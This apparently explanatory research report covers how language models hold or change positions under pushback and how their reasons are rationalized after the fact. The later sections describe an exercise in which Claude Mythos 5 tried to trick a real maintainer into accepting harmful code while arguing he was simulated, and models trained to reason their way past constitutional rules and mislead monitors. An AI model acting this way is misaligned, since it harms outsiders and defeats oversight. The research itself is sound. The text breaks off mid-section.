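A model that changes its answer may be returning to its usual one. Suppose a model recommends closing the street in 80 of 100 fresh conversations and keeping it open in 20. If its earlier answer had no effect, the model would switch in 80% of replays of a conversation that began with "keep it open", even without pushback. Huang and Zhang call this baseline a memoryless redraw. If the model switches in only 40% of replays, the earlier answer is making it less likely to switch.

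On the moral stories, the models changed their answers far less often than this baseline predicts. The same was true of most arithmetic problems in a separate test. On the hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers without pushback, although a newly sampled answer would have differed from the original 27% to 41% of the time.

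Huang and Zhang also replayed conversations starting from an answer that was unusual for the model. Under the opposite-opinion line, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than in the control. They did so almost regardless of which line the user gave, which suggests that the cause was their own preference rather than deference to the user. To avoid mistaking such a return for a response to pushback, a reviewer can ask the opening question in about 20 fresh conversations before testing the transcript.

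Replacing the model's reply with another of its replies that reached the same verdict made almost no difference. The largest change across 30 comparisons was 4.6 points. A reply's wording and arguments thus seem to matter much less than its verdict.

### What planted reasons add

To measure how much reasons contribute, Huang and Zhang planted a verdict in the model's turn, either alone, with a rationale the model had written at its usual length, or with one it had written at twice that length. They then replayed each version with and without pushback.

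The table gives the results without pushback for 321 pairings of a model and a question in which the planted verdict opposed the model's usual answer. A lower figure means that the planted text held the model more firmly to an answer it would otherwise rarely choose.

| Text in the model's turn | Answers that changed without pushback |
|---|---|
| None (calculated for a fresh draw) | 79% |
| Verdict alone | 42% |
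| Verdict with a rationale | 31% |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% |
| The model's own unusual reply | 33% |

The verdict lowered the rate by 37 points. Adding the rationale lowered it by about another 10, and doubling the rationale's length lowered it by less than 2 more.

Reasons added much less when the model faced an opposite opinion. Huang and Zhang tested this with planted verdicts that matched the model's usual answer. Across nine models, adding a rationale to the verdict reduced the opinion's effect by only 3.1 points compared with the verdict alone. Four of the models barely moved even when the verdict had no rationale, so there was little effect to reduce. Across the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points. The rationale reduced the opinion's effect by more than 5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 easier to move.

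Much of this small benefit may not come from the arguments. Huang and Zhang replaced the rationale with filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument. In the four Claude models, the filler protected the answer almost as well, with an average difference of 2.2 points. They also tested two models with filler that didn't claim careful thought. The rationale protected the answer better than this filler by 14.2 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, but not in GPT-5.6 Luna, where the filler was more than twice as long. The content of an argument can therefore help protect a position, but among these models the evidence for this is clear only in Haiku.

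### A worked example

Anchoring an answer is easy to confuse with protecting it against pushback. In this invented example, an experimenter replays the street conversation twice, first with only "yes" in the model's turn and then with "yes" and the reasons for it.

| Model's earlier turn | Changes without pushback | Changes with pushback | Effect of pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
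| Verdict with reasons | 6% | 25% | 19 points |

The reasons reduced answer changes by 6 points in replays without pushback and by 5 points in replays with it. Pushback therefore added about as many changes with the reasons as without them, so the reasons anchored the answer but didn't protect it from pushback. Comparing only the replays with pushback would make the 5-point reduction look like protection.

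Comparing the rows by subtraction can mislead when the baselines are very different. Another method is to calculate the share of answers that changed under pushback among those that would otherwise have stayed the same. With the bare verdict, 88% would have stayed the same and 18 points changed, which is 20%. With reasons, 94% would have stayed the same and 19 points changed, which is also 20%. Both methods lead to the same conclusion in this case.

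The experimenter also needs enough replays. With 200 in each of the four cells, the 95% interval for the 1-point difference in effects would run from about −9 to +11 points, so the reasons could have had a substantial effect in either direction. Narrowing the interval to about ±3 points would take roughly 2,400 replays per cell.

A real result from SycoLens can mislead in the same way. In the arithmetic problems, adding a calculated value to a bare verdict increased the effect of pushback by 16 to 17 points, mostly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict less often without pushback. That baseline rate was 13.3% for bare verdicts and 2.4% for verdicts with a value. Under the opposite opinion, the model changed verdicts with a value only 5.7 points more often than bare ones.

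### Reasons that the model can check

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems have right answers. In one, two counters start at 60 and 10 and follow a fixed rule for 54 rounds. The question is whether the first counter ends above or below 93.5. It ends at 87, so the right answer is "below".

On 21 problems of this kind, they planted the correct answer in Claude Sonnet 4.6's turn. Pushback made the model change its answer 4 to 6 points more often when the planted text contained the full round-by-round derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it contained only the final value and verdict. Filler claiming that the model had checked the work gave about a third of the derivation's protection when the pushback stated the opposite opinion, and about three quarters when it was "I don't think your answer is right." The steps themselves gave clear additional protection only against the opposite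 opinion.

They then put an error into one round and carried it through to a wrong answer. The corrupted derivation also protected its answer, reducing the correcting effect of pushback by 29 points for "I don't think your answer is right" and by 41 points for "Are you sure?" compared with a bare wrong value. Sonnet still gave up the corrupted derivation more often than the correct one, in 57% versus 6% of replies to the first challenge and 38% versus 4% of replies to the second.

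The evidence is weaker on new problems. For Sonnet, the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer statistically clear, although a corrupted derivation still made wrong answers harder to change. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a corrupted derivation made the answer harder to change when the user disputed it, but easier to change when the user stated the opposite opinion. Only the new problems test corrupted derivations against an opposite opinion, because a wording error in the original test had turned that opinion into an endorsement.

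It also matters whether a model checks its work before changing its answer. Under most of the polite pushback, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pushback, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku often switched without doing any calculations. In the 54-round problem, it first chose the correct side and gave the final value as 93. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculations and changed the value to 94, which put the answer on the wrong side.

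Both models would count as "changing their answer", although Sonnet was usually correcting itself and Haiku was giving in. Models that resist false claims about equally well can also differ in how readily they accept corrections. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which challenged models on questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims nearly as well and accepted far more corrections.

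### Running the test on a real transcript

A reviewer can adapt these methods to the street conversation, or to any transcript where the model is available for replay.

1. Write down the stance as one fixed sentence, then ask the original question in fresh conversations to find the model's usual answer.
2. Cut the transcript just before the challenge. Prepare versions in which the model's turns contain the original reasons, only its verdicts, or its verdicts with filler of the same length.
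3. Add the same challenge to each version, and make a matched control without it. The challenge should resemble the one in the transcript. For the street, this means the report about takings and not just "Are you sure?"
4. Ask for the answer in the same way each time, with enough room for the model to think.
5. Repeat each version many times and calculate the effect of the challenge for each. Report the rates with and without the challenge as well.
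6. Repeat the test with a transcript in which the model starts from the opposite stance, and with a challenge that ought *not* to change its mind.

The placement of a challenge and questions about confidence can both distort the results. Ni found that a wrong answer given without an argument did more harm just before the model replied than before the question, while a wrong answer with a false argument did more harm before the question. The challenge therefore has to appear in the same place in every trial. Any question about confidence should go in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking about confidence usually lowered resistance in Huang and colleagues' persuasion tests.

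The length limit on replies can also affect the results. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that small models seemed to cave when they couldn't finish their reasoning, but that when they could finish, self-correction was usually the larger effect. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, so current flagship models may be less sensitive to the limit, but setting a generous one has little downside.

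The form of the question can change the result even more. In SycoLens, the effect of a dispute on Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 21.7 points to 4.2 when the experimenters asked for a yes or no instead of a short free reply. Pressure also tended to push models towards the word "no", whichever position it stood for. A reviewer who needs yes-or-no answers should therefore ask in half of the replays whether the town should close the street, and in the other half whether it should keep the street open to cars.

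### Varying the number of reasons

SycoLens tests one earlier turn and one line of pushback, but justification escalation involves reasons that build up over many turns. No published study seems to vary the number of reasons in the model's own replies while holding the rest of the conversation fixed. Huang and Zhang come closest by doubling the length of the rationale, but that doesn't necessarily double the number of reasons in it.

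Other studies vary the challenge. In *Who Flips?*, lengthening an argument for a wrong answer from one sentence to ten made little difference to its success on average, although longer arguments worked better on two small Qwen models. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), rebuttals with full reasoning persuaded models more often than rebuttals that gave only an answer. Both studies tested reasons against the model's position, and the model may treat its own reasons differently.

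Multi-turn studies usually let the model's replies vary freely. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) found that, under repeated pushback, models changed about 10% of initially correct answers in later turns and up to 50% of initially wrong ones by the fourth turn. The models were probably less sure of the wrong answers from the start, so this doesn't show that their earlier replies had any effect. The rise in confidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates can't be attributed specifically to the reasons given either.

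Replaying a scripted conversation could separate the effect of reasons from the effects of length and of repeating the position. The experimenter would write a street conversation in which the model says "yes" three times and the user's messages are neutral and make sense after any reply. The model's turns would contain a total of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 reasons, which the same model had written in separate sessions. Four more versions would replace the reasons with filler of the same length. Every version would end either with the report about takings or with no challenge. None of the reasons should mention takings, because a model that had already answered the objection would have good grounds to resist it.

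If reasons harden the stance, the report should have less effect as reasons are added, and the drop should be larger than when filler is added instead. If answers change less often only when the report is absent, the reasons are anchoring the answer. If filler reduces the report's effect as much as reasons do, length is the more likely cause.

Having more reasons can legitimately make someone harder to persuade. The experimenter should therefore also run the test with the model starting from "keep it open", to see whether it ignores the same report whichever position it starts from.

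With 36 cells and 2,400 replays per cell, this design would take about 86,000 replays, roughly a ninth of the SycoLens total. It would be better to spread them over a hundred policy questions than to use them all on a question about one street. Replays of the same question tend to resemble each other, though, so the estimates would be less precise than those from 86,000 independent replays.

Another version would put all eight reasons in the first reply and make each later reply a bare "yes". If eight reasons spread over three turns harden the stance more than the same eight given at once, the gradual build-up has its own effect.

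## Telling whether the reasons came after the decision

Replaying a conversation with and without its reasons shows whether they make a position harder to change, but not whether they led to it. In the street conversation, the model might have weighed safety against traffic and concluded that the street should close, or it might have leaned towards closure as soon as it read the question and added the safety argument because an answer needs a reason. Either way, it would have written that people on foot are safer without through traffic.

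Whether a reason came before or after the decision matters when someone challenges that reason. For example, a model might support closing a road on safety grounds. If safety concerns led it to that answer, good evidence that the closure pushes dangerous traffic into side streets should change its answer. If the model wrote the safety argument for an answer it already had, it may respond to the same evidence by only switching to another argument.

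### Answers that visibly came first

In early chat models, the order was often plain from the text. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? (It always was.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? (There never was.)
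- Can a traveller get from one city to another using these 12 flights? (It was never possible.)

GPT-4 began its answers with "yes" or "no" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4% of the time, although the questions are hard to answer without intermediate steps. GPT-4 answered 83.4% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.1%, and both models justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 said no.

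Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model makes an early mistake and then further false claims that it would otherwise reject. In separate sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87.0% of the false claims it had used as support, and ChatGPT rejected 67.4%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 96.6% for impossible flight routes to 36.9% for false factors. The correct answer to these checking questions was "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would also have scored well. A fairer check would include true claims.

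Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT, so most of the mistakes came from answering before reasoning. But GPT-4 still supported 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers with claims it could recognize as false.

According to a later paper, *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the model's association with the wrong output. This is a simple explanation of how a model can snowball without any drive to be consistent. It also fits the corrupted derivations that protected wrong answers in Huang and Zhang's replays.

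The 2023 error rates are weak evidence about current models, many of which reason before they answer. But these models may still decide on an answer before they finish reasoning, so researchers have had to use other methods to find when they decide.

### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B:

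1. Let the model finish its reasoning, and save the text.
2. Go back to the start and make the model answer with no reasoning at all.
3. Restore the first sentence of the reasoning, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it.
4. Repeat with two sentences, then three, and so on to the end.
5. Find the last point at which the forced answer changed.

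On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 3.6 times on average, often returning to the earlier answer within three sentences. When Datta and colleagues counted only changes that lasted for several sentences, the average fell to 0.6. The table shows how often the model made no lasting change, meaning its answer without reasoning was also its final answer.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
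|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Maths problems | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |

The models had nearly always chosen a tool before they began to reason, but they usually changed their answers to maths problems while reasoning. The paper's main figure, that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, combines results from these very different tasks. None of the tasks asked for an opinion, so it isn't clear which pattern a question about closing a street would follow.

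When Qwen3-4B changed its answer, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the last change. On three harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after that point. Some of this text may be padding, but some may be checking, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Stopping Qwen3-4B early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, so the later text rarely corrected anything, although it may have been able to. A forced answer is also only the model's best guess at that moment, which it might have dropped readily.

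This test requires the model's full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, meet both requirements, but the test doesn't require access to a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It can't be run on a service that hides or encrypts the reasoning.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

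A researcher who has a model's weights can look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tried this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The four yes-or-no tasks were spotting anachronisms, making logical deductions, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

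The researchers recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations from training questions that the model later answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. This gave a direction pointing from "no" to "yes". For each new question, they scored how closely the activations matched this direction. This kind of simple classifier is called a *probe*.

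The probe's accuracy is given as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a subtly wrong version. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed with reasoning removed | Answers changed with wrong reasoning |
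|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social acceptability, the probe could almost always predict the final answer. It did worst on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the models working out those answers while they reason. The results for individual models don't quite fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points of accuracy from reasoning on that task, yet its answers were the easiest to predict, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest. A weak model's answers may be too erratic for any probe to predict.

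The anachronism results also show that an early answer isn't necessarily firm. The probe was nearly perfect there, but wrong reasoning still overturned more than half of the answers in every model. A reviewer who finds that a model decided early still has to test whether its position is hard to change.

A probe can show that information about the answer is present without showing that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting a general concept such as "implausible" rather than a decision. To test whether the model uses the information, Cox and colleagues *steered* each model towards the opposite answer by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it wrote. As a control, they steered equally hard in random directions. The probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions in every case, with the clearest advantage in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Random directions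 also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing.

Steering a model toward a different answer sometimes changed its written reasons to match. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases, the reasons stayed true but the conclusion contradicted them. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

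GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47, the premises were false but supported the answer. In 40, the premises were true but didn't support it, and in 108 they were false and didn't support it. Steering therefore often damaged the reasoning instead of just redirecting it. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly.

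Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, may make more of the decision in their written reasoning than other models do. Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS-20B, and steering hardly changed its answers. The probe was also much weaker, except on anachronisms. Results from a single model aren't enough to establish that reasoning models differ in this way.

### Separating hinted answers from independent ones

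Knowing that an answer came early doesn't tell us what caused it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore supplied a possible cause themselves by adding hints to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. They asked Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B each question without a hint, then with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the question's formatting, or an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn.

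Suppose a model chooses A when given a hint towards A. If it chooses B without the hint, the hint probably drove its answer. If it still chooses A, it would have given that answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin call the hint-driven cases "motivated reasoning", a narrower use of the term than usual because the model need not have any goal beyond answering the question.

They then trained probes to separate hint-driven answers from independent ones, and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a monitor that read the full text. For the expert and tag hints, they left out cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor did after reading all of it. A probe applied after the reasoning did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly better for Llama.

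The researchers also used a probe to predict, before the model began reasoning, which answers would switch to the hinted option. The reported average AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. At the low end, the probe would rank a hint-driven case above one that wasn't hint-driven only about two times in three, so it could help choose transcripts for review but couldn't establish whether the hint drove a particular answer.

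When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions that included an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell nearly to chance in the middle and rose back to 95% near the end. The model seemed to return to the hint as it concluded, even when it never mentioned the hint.

GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might do better in this comparison. The probes were trained on up to 3,200 questions per dataset, with the same kinds of hint as in the test, and may not recognize pressures that arise without a planted hint. A reviewer who can replay a conversation may not need probes, because they can ask the same question without the hint and compare the answers. The researchers used this matched control to obtain the correct labels, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Probes are more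 useful when there are too many conversations to replay.

Planting an answer in the model's own turn changed more answers than either of the other two hints. This experiment is the closest of the group to justification escalation, but its models were also asked to explain their reasoning, rather than to think step by step as in the others. Some models may have treated this as a request to defend the planted answer.

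### Training a model towards a conclusion

A monitor can do worse when it sees a model's reasoning than when it doesn't. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct towards one kind of answer and then told it to give the opposite kind.

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded it for choosing the safe, risky, immediate or delayed option in everyday decisions. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the training used the best and worst of them. After each of ten rounds, they tested the model with a "constitution" in its instructions that required the opposite of what they had rewarded.

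As training went on, the models broke the constitution more often and gave more strained reasons for doing so. One argued that a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Models trained towards safe choices and models trained towards risky ones both found reasons to disregard their instructions. Since they argued for opposite choices, their training explains the arguments better than the merits of either option do. Anderson and colleagues used the same logic when they led people to opposite beliefs.

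Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One author rated 50 examples from a single setting, matching Gemini's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. When the ratings were split into two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the cutoff.

Howe and Carroll then used the original, untrained Llama model as a monitor, giving it the constitution and the final answer, once without the reasoning and once with it. With more training of the model being monitored, there were more cases where the monitor correctly flagged a violation without the reasoning but approved the same answer with it. With Gemini as the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases, whatever the amount of training. It would therefore be sensible to run a small monitor both ways and send the disagreements to a person or a stronger model.

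Part of the effect came from the prompt. In the four decision settings, the researchers instructed the model to say which answer it believed was correct before working through the constitution, so the decision came first by design. When they removed that step, the models obeyed more often, but obedience still declined in most settings. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on one small model, and deliberately rewarded the forbidden behaviour throughout. The results show that training can produce this pattern, but not how often ordinary training does.

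Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. If a model searched only for reasons to take the immediate reward and recorded that search accurately, its written reasoning would be faithful but still misleading. Confirming that the written reasoning influenced the answer therefore doesn't show that the model considered both sides.

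### Measuring the pull of a known answer

Some developers deliberately have models produce reasons after the answer is known. In *reverse chain-of-thought generation*, they give a model a question and its answer, ask for reasoning that connects the two, and use the result to train other models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly the known answer shapes this reasoning and define three kinds of *anchoring*.

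**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much more predictable the reasoning becomes when the model can see the answer:

trajectory anchoring = average of [uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with it]

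The uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions. If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If adding the answer leaves only two equally likely tokens, the entropy falls to 1 bit, a difference of 1 bit. The score averages these differences over the whole text.

**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the answer is to predict once the model has seen the reasoning. If the answer averages 4 bits of surprise per token when the model has seen only the question, and 3 bits when it has also seen the reasoning, then the reasoning has removed a quarter of the surprise and the score is 0.25. Good reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score isn't a fault in itself.

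Peng and colleagues compared several instructions, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 5,000 examples for each. The table shows each instruction's score, scaled against reference texts. Lower scores mean less dependence on the known answer.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
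| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline the kinds of steps first, then write | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to conceal the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing more dependent on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep it in mind. This is only an analogy, because they didn't observe the model monitoring itself for the forbidden answer.

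Readers would have struggled to notice the difference. Two LLM judges scored how much the reasoning seemed to depend on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave averages of 3.56 for the plain instruction and 3.59 for concealment, and GPT-5.4 gave 4.48 and 4.38. Reasoning that presents its conclusion only at the end may therefore look more independent than it is.

Only lexical anchoring can be measured from the text alone. The other two require the probabilities a model assigns to text it is given, which usually means running an open-weight model.

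### Sound reasons for an early answer

If these tests showed that a model had settled on closing the street before writing a word, its safety argument could still be sound. Without the tests, we therefore can't assume that a convincing safety argument produced the recommendation.

A plausible reason could justify a decision without having caused it. The model could have written the same justification even if its recommendation came from the user's wording or a habit learned in training. Only a matched control can test this: the experimenter removes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the recommendation changes. The result covers only the cause that the experimenter removed. Reading the justification more carefully can't settle the matter, and neither can asking the model, because its account of its own decision is another rationale.

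An answer chosen before the reasoning can still be right. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and the proof is no weaker for that. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that is already confident would waste effort working everything out again, and may do better to trust its first answer than to follow a slip in its later reasoning. Answering first does harm when the answer is wrong, because the model may then invent support for it.

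Both points hold because they concern different questions. Whether the town should close the street depends on whether the safety argument is sound, which anyone can check without knowing when the model generated it. But predicting what would change the model's recommendation requires knowing what produced it. A reviewer looking for justification escalation has to keep these questions separate, or they will mistake a model with excellent arguments for one that is open to persuasion.

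### From single answers to conversations

In a conversation, every reason the model gives after its first "yes" comes after a commitment, so part of the order is visible without a test. We still need a test to tell whether the model reconsiders when it meets an objection or settles on the same answer before it starts to reply. The table adapts the tests to the street conversation.

| Test | What to do | What it requires |
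|---|---|---|
| Separate check | Ask in a new session whether takings usually recover after a year, among other claims known to be true or false | Ordinary access to the model |
| Removed commitment | Delete the model's earlier recommendations and ask for its answer to the takings report | A way to edit the conversation |
| Forced answer | Ask for "yes" or "no" straight after the report, then again after each sentence of the model's reply | A way to make the model continue from a partial reply |
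| Trajectory anchoring | Compare how predictable the later reasons are with and without the first "yes" in the context | Probabilities for supplied text |
| Probe | Train it on many conversations with and without an earlier "yes" | The weights |

The separate check takes the least effort, and it can flag individual reasons as suspect. If the model asserted the claim about recovery while defending closure but rejects it when asked about it alone, it probably made the claim because it was defending closure. The new session should include any facts from the conversation that bear on the claim, since otherwise the model may answer differently just because it has less information.

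In the forced-answer test, if the model answers "yes" both straight after the report and after explaining itself, its explanation didn't change the answer. But the same would happen if the report were weak and the model rightly discounted it. Repeating the test with a decisive objection would help, because a model that can still be persuaded should then change its answer, either at once or while it reasons.

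None of these experiments followed a position through several rounds of objections, during which a reason's role can change. The safety argument may not have influenced the first "yes" but may still help to maintain it later, as planted rationales helped to maintain unusual verdicts in Huang and Zhang's replays.

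## A worked case: agents that argued their targets were simulated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to find hidden data on a practice network. When its attempts failed, the model tried to trick a real software maintainer outside the exercise into accepting harmful code, while stating that the maintainer was a simulated character. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

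The maintainer was real, so this question has a right answer, unlike the one about closing a street. Investigators could also read the model's full chain of thought and replay the transcript, so they could compare its reasons with the facts and with what it did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices enabled the incident to some degree. Those choices explain how the model could reach a stranger, but not why it argued that the stranger wasn't real.

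### New evidence, old plan

To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited what the model could read about its own earlier work. AISI published their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, on 23 October 2026.

They made a compaction summary of the transcript up to just before the model's main step against the maintainer. In it, they replaced loaded words such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people", then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed or corrected details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. Others stated that the maintainer was outside the exercise, or that real people would bear the consequences.

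In some replays of each version, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Each model resumed the task 25 times at each of nine numbers of clarifications, from zero to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 sorted the conduct in each run into five categories, which the researchers merged into "continued the attack" and "did not". Preparing a harmful action counted as continuing, even if the model didn't complete the attack.

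After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. Because there were only 25 runs at that level, the true share of runs in which it would stop could be as high as about 12%, but chance can't explain such a wide gap between what it said and what it did.

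The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, but the plain instruction stopped the other 22, when 16 clarifications alone had stopped none. A developer would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or a user message, where it might have worked even better.

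The gap has at least two possible explanations besides a disregard for the facts. One is that the edited summary still contained the model's ranked list of next steps, including further action against the maintainer. A model may simply follow such a list when it resumes work, but it has no list to follow when it answers a question. The evidence clearly failed to override the plan, but we can't tell how much of the conduct came from the plan itself. A matched control would delete only those steps from the summary.

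The other explanation is that a model may not consider harm while it works, and does so only when asked. In the runs where models attacked, their chains of thought considered harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Many attacks therefore went ahead with no written argument that they were harmless. Unless the models relied on such an argument without writing it down, they didn't need one to act.

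Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training works better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They had no access to the details of that training, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Fifteen bad reasons for one conclusion

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave reasons that didn't support their answers. The researchers listed 15 types of reason they judged clearly invalid and had Opus 5 check each answer for each type. This resembles the coding of reasons in the street conversation, except that these reasons come from answers to the researchers' questions. A preliminary look at Mythos 5's chain of thought in the same samples found similar errors.

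The most common type, listed at 90%, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many real developers use such assistants. Another, listed at 34%, was that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because an exercise has to be solvable. This argument is circular because it assumes the exercise's designers intended the model to go through the maintainer. Two other types depend on the same assumption, so the 15 types in the catalogue are not all independent mistakes.

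A reason is evidence for "simulated" only if the observation is more likely when the person is simulated than when the person is real:

odds of "simulated" afterwards = odds before × P(observation if simulated) / P(observation if real)

Suppose the odds that the project is staged are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the instruction file is equally common in staged and real projects, finding one doesn't change the odds. The file could be weak evidence of staging, since a designer who wanted an AI agent as a target would be sure to include one, but even if it were twice as common in staged projects, the probability would rise only to 33%.

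The bigger danger is counting the same clue repeatedly. Mythos 5 also cited the maintainer's profile, which mentioned AI coding tools. The profile and the file are both signs that this developer uses AI. If a reasoner treated three such signs as independent and doubled the odds for each, the probability would rise from 20% to 67%.

Every invalid justification in the study supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than the other models, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning aimed at finishing the task.

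The one-sidedness of the bad reasons is limited evidence because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing for "real" had good reasons available and less need for bad ones. A fairer test would add a case in which the model could finish its task only by concluding that a simulated person was real. If the bad reasons then favoured "real", the task would be the likely cause. If they still favoured "simulated", the model might just tend to conclude that things are simulated, whatever its task.

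Another experiment gives some sign of such a habit. The researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Every Mythos 5 run ended with the answer "simulated", while most runs of the other models ended with "real". However, the environment was simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear what a reasonable model should have concluded.

### How other models behaved

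The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would act against outsiders. The table shows how often each model attempted the final harmful step, and whether it continued the original attack when its own answers counted against doing so.

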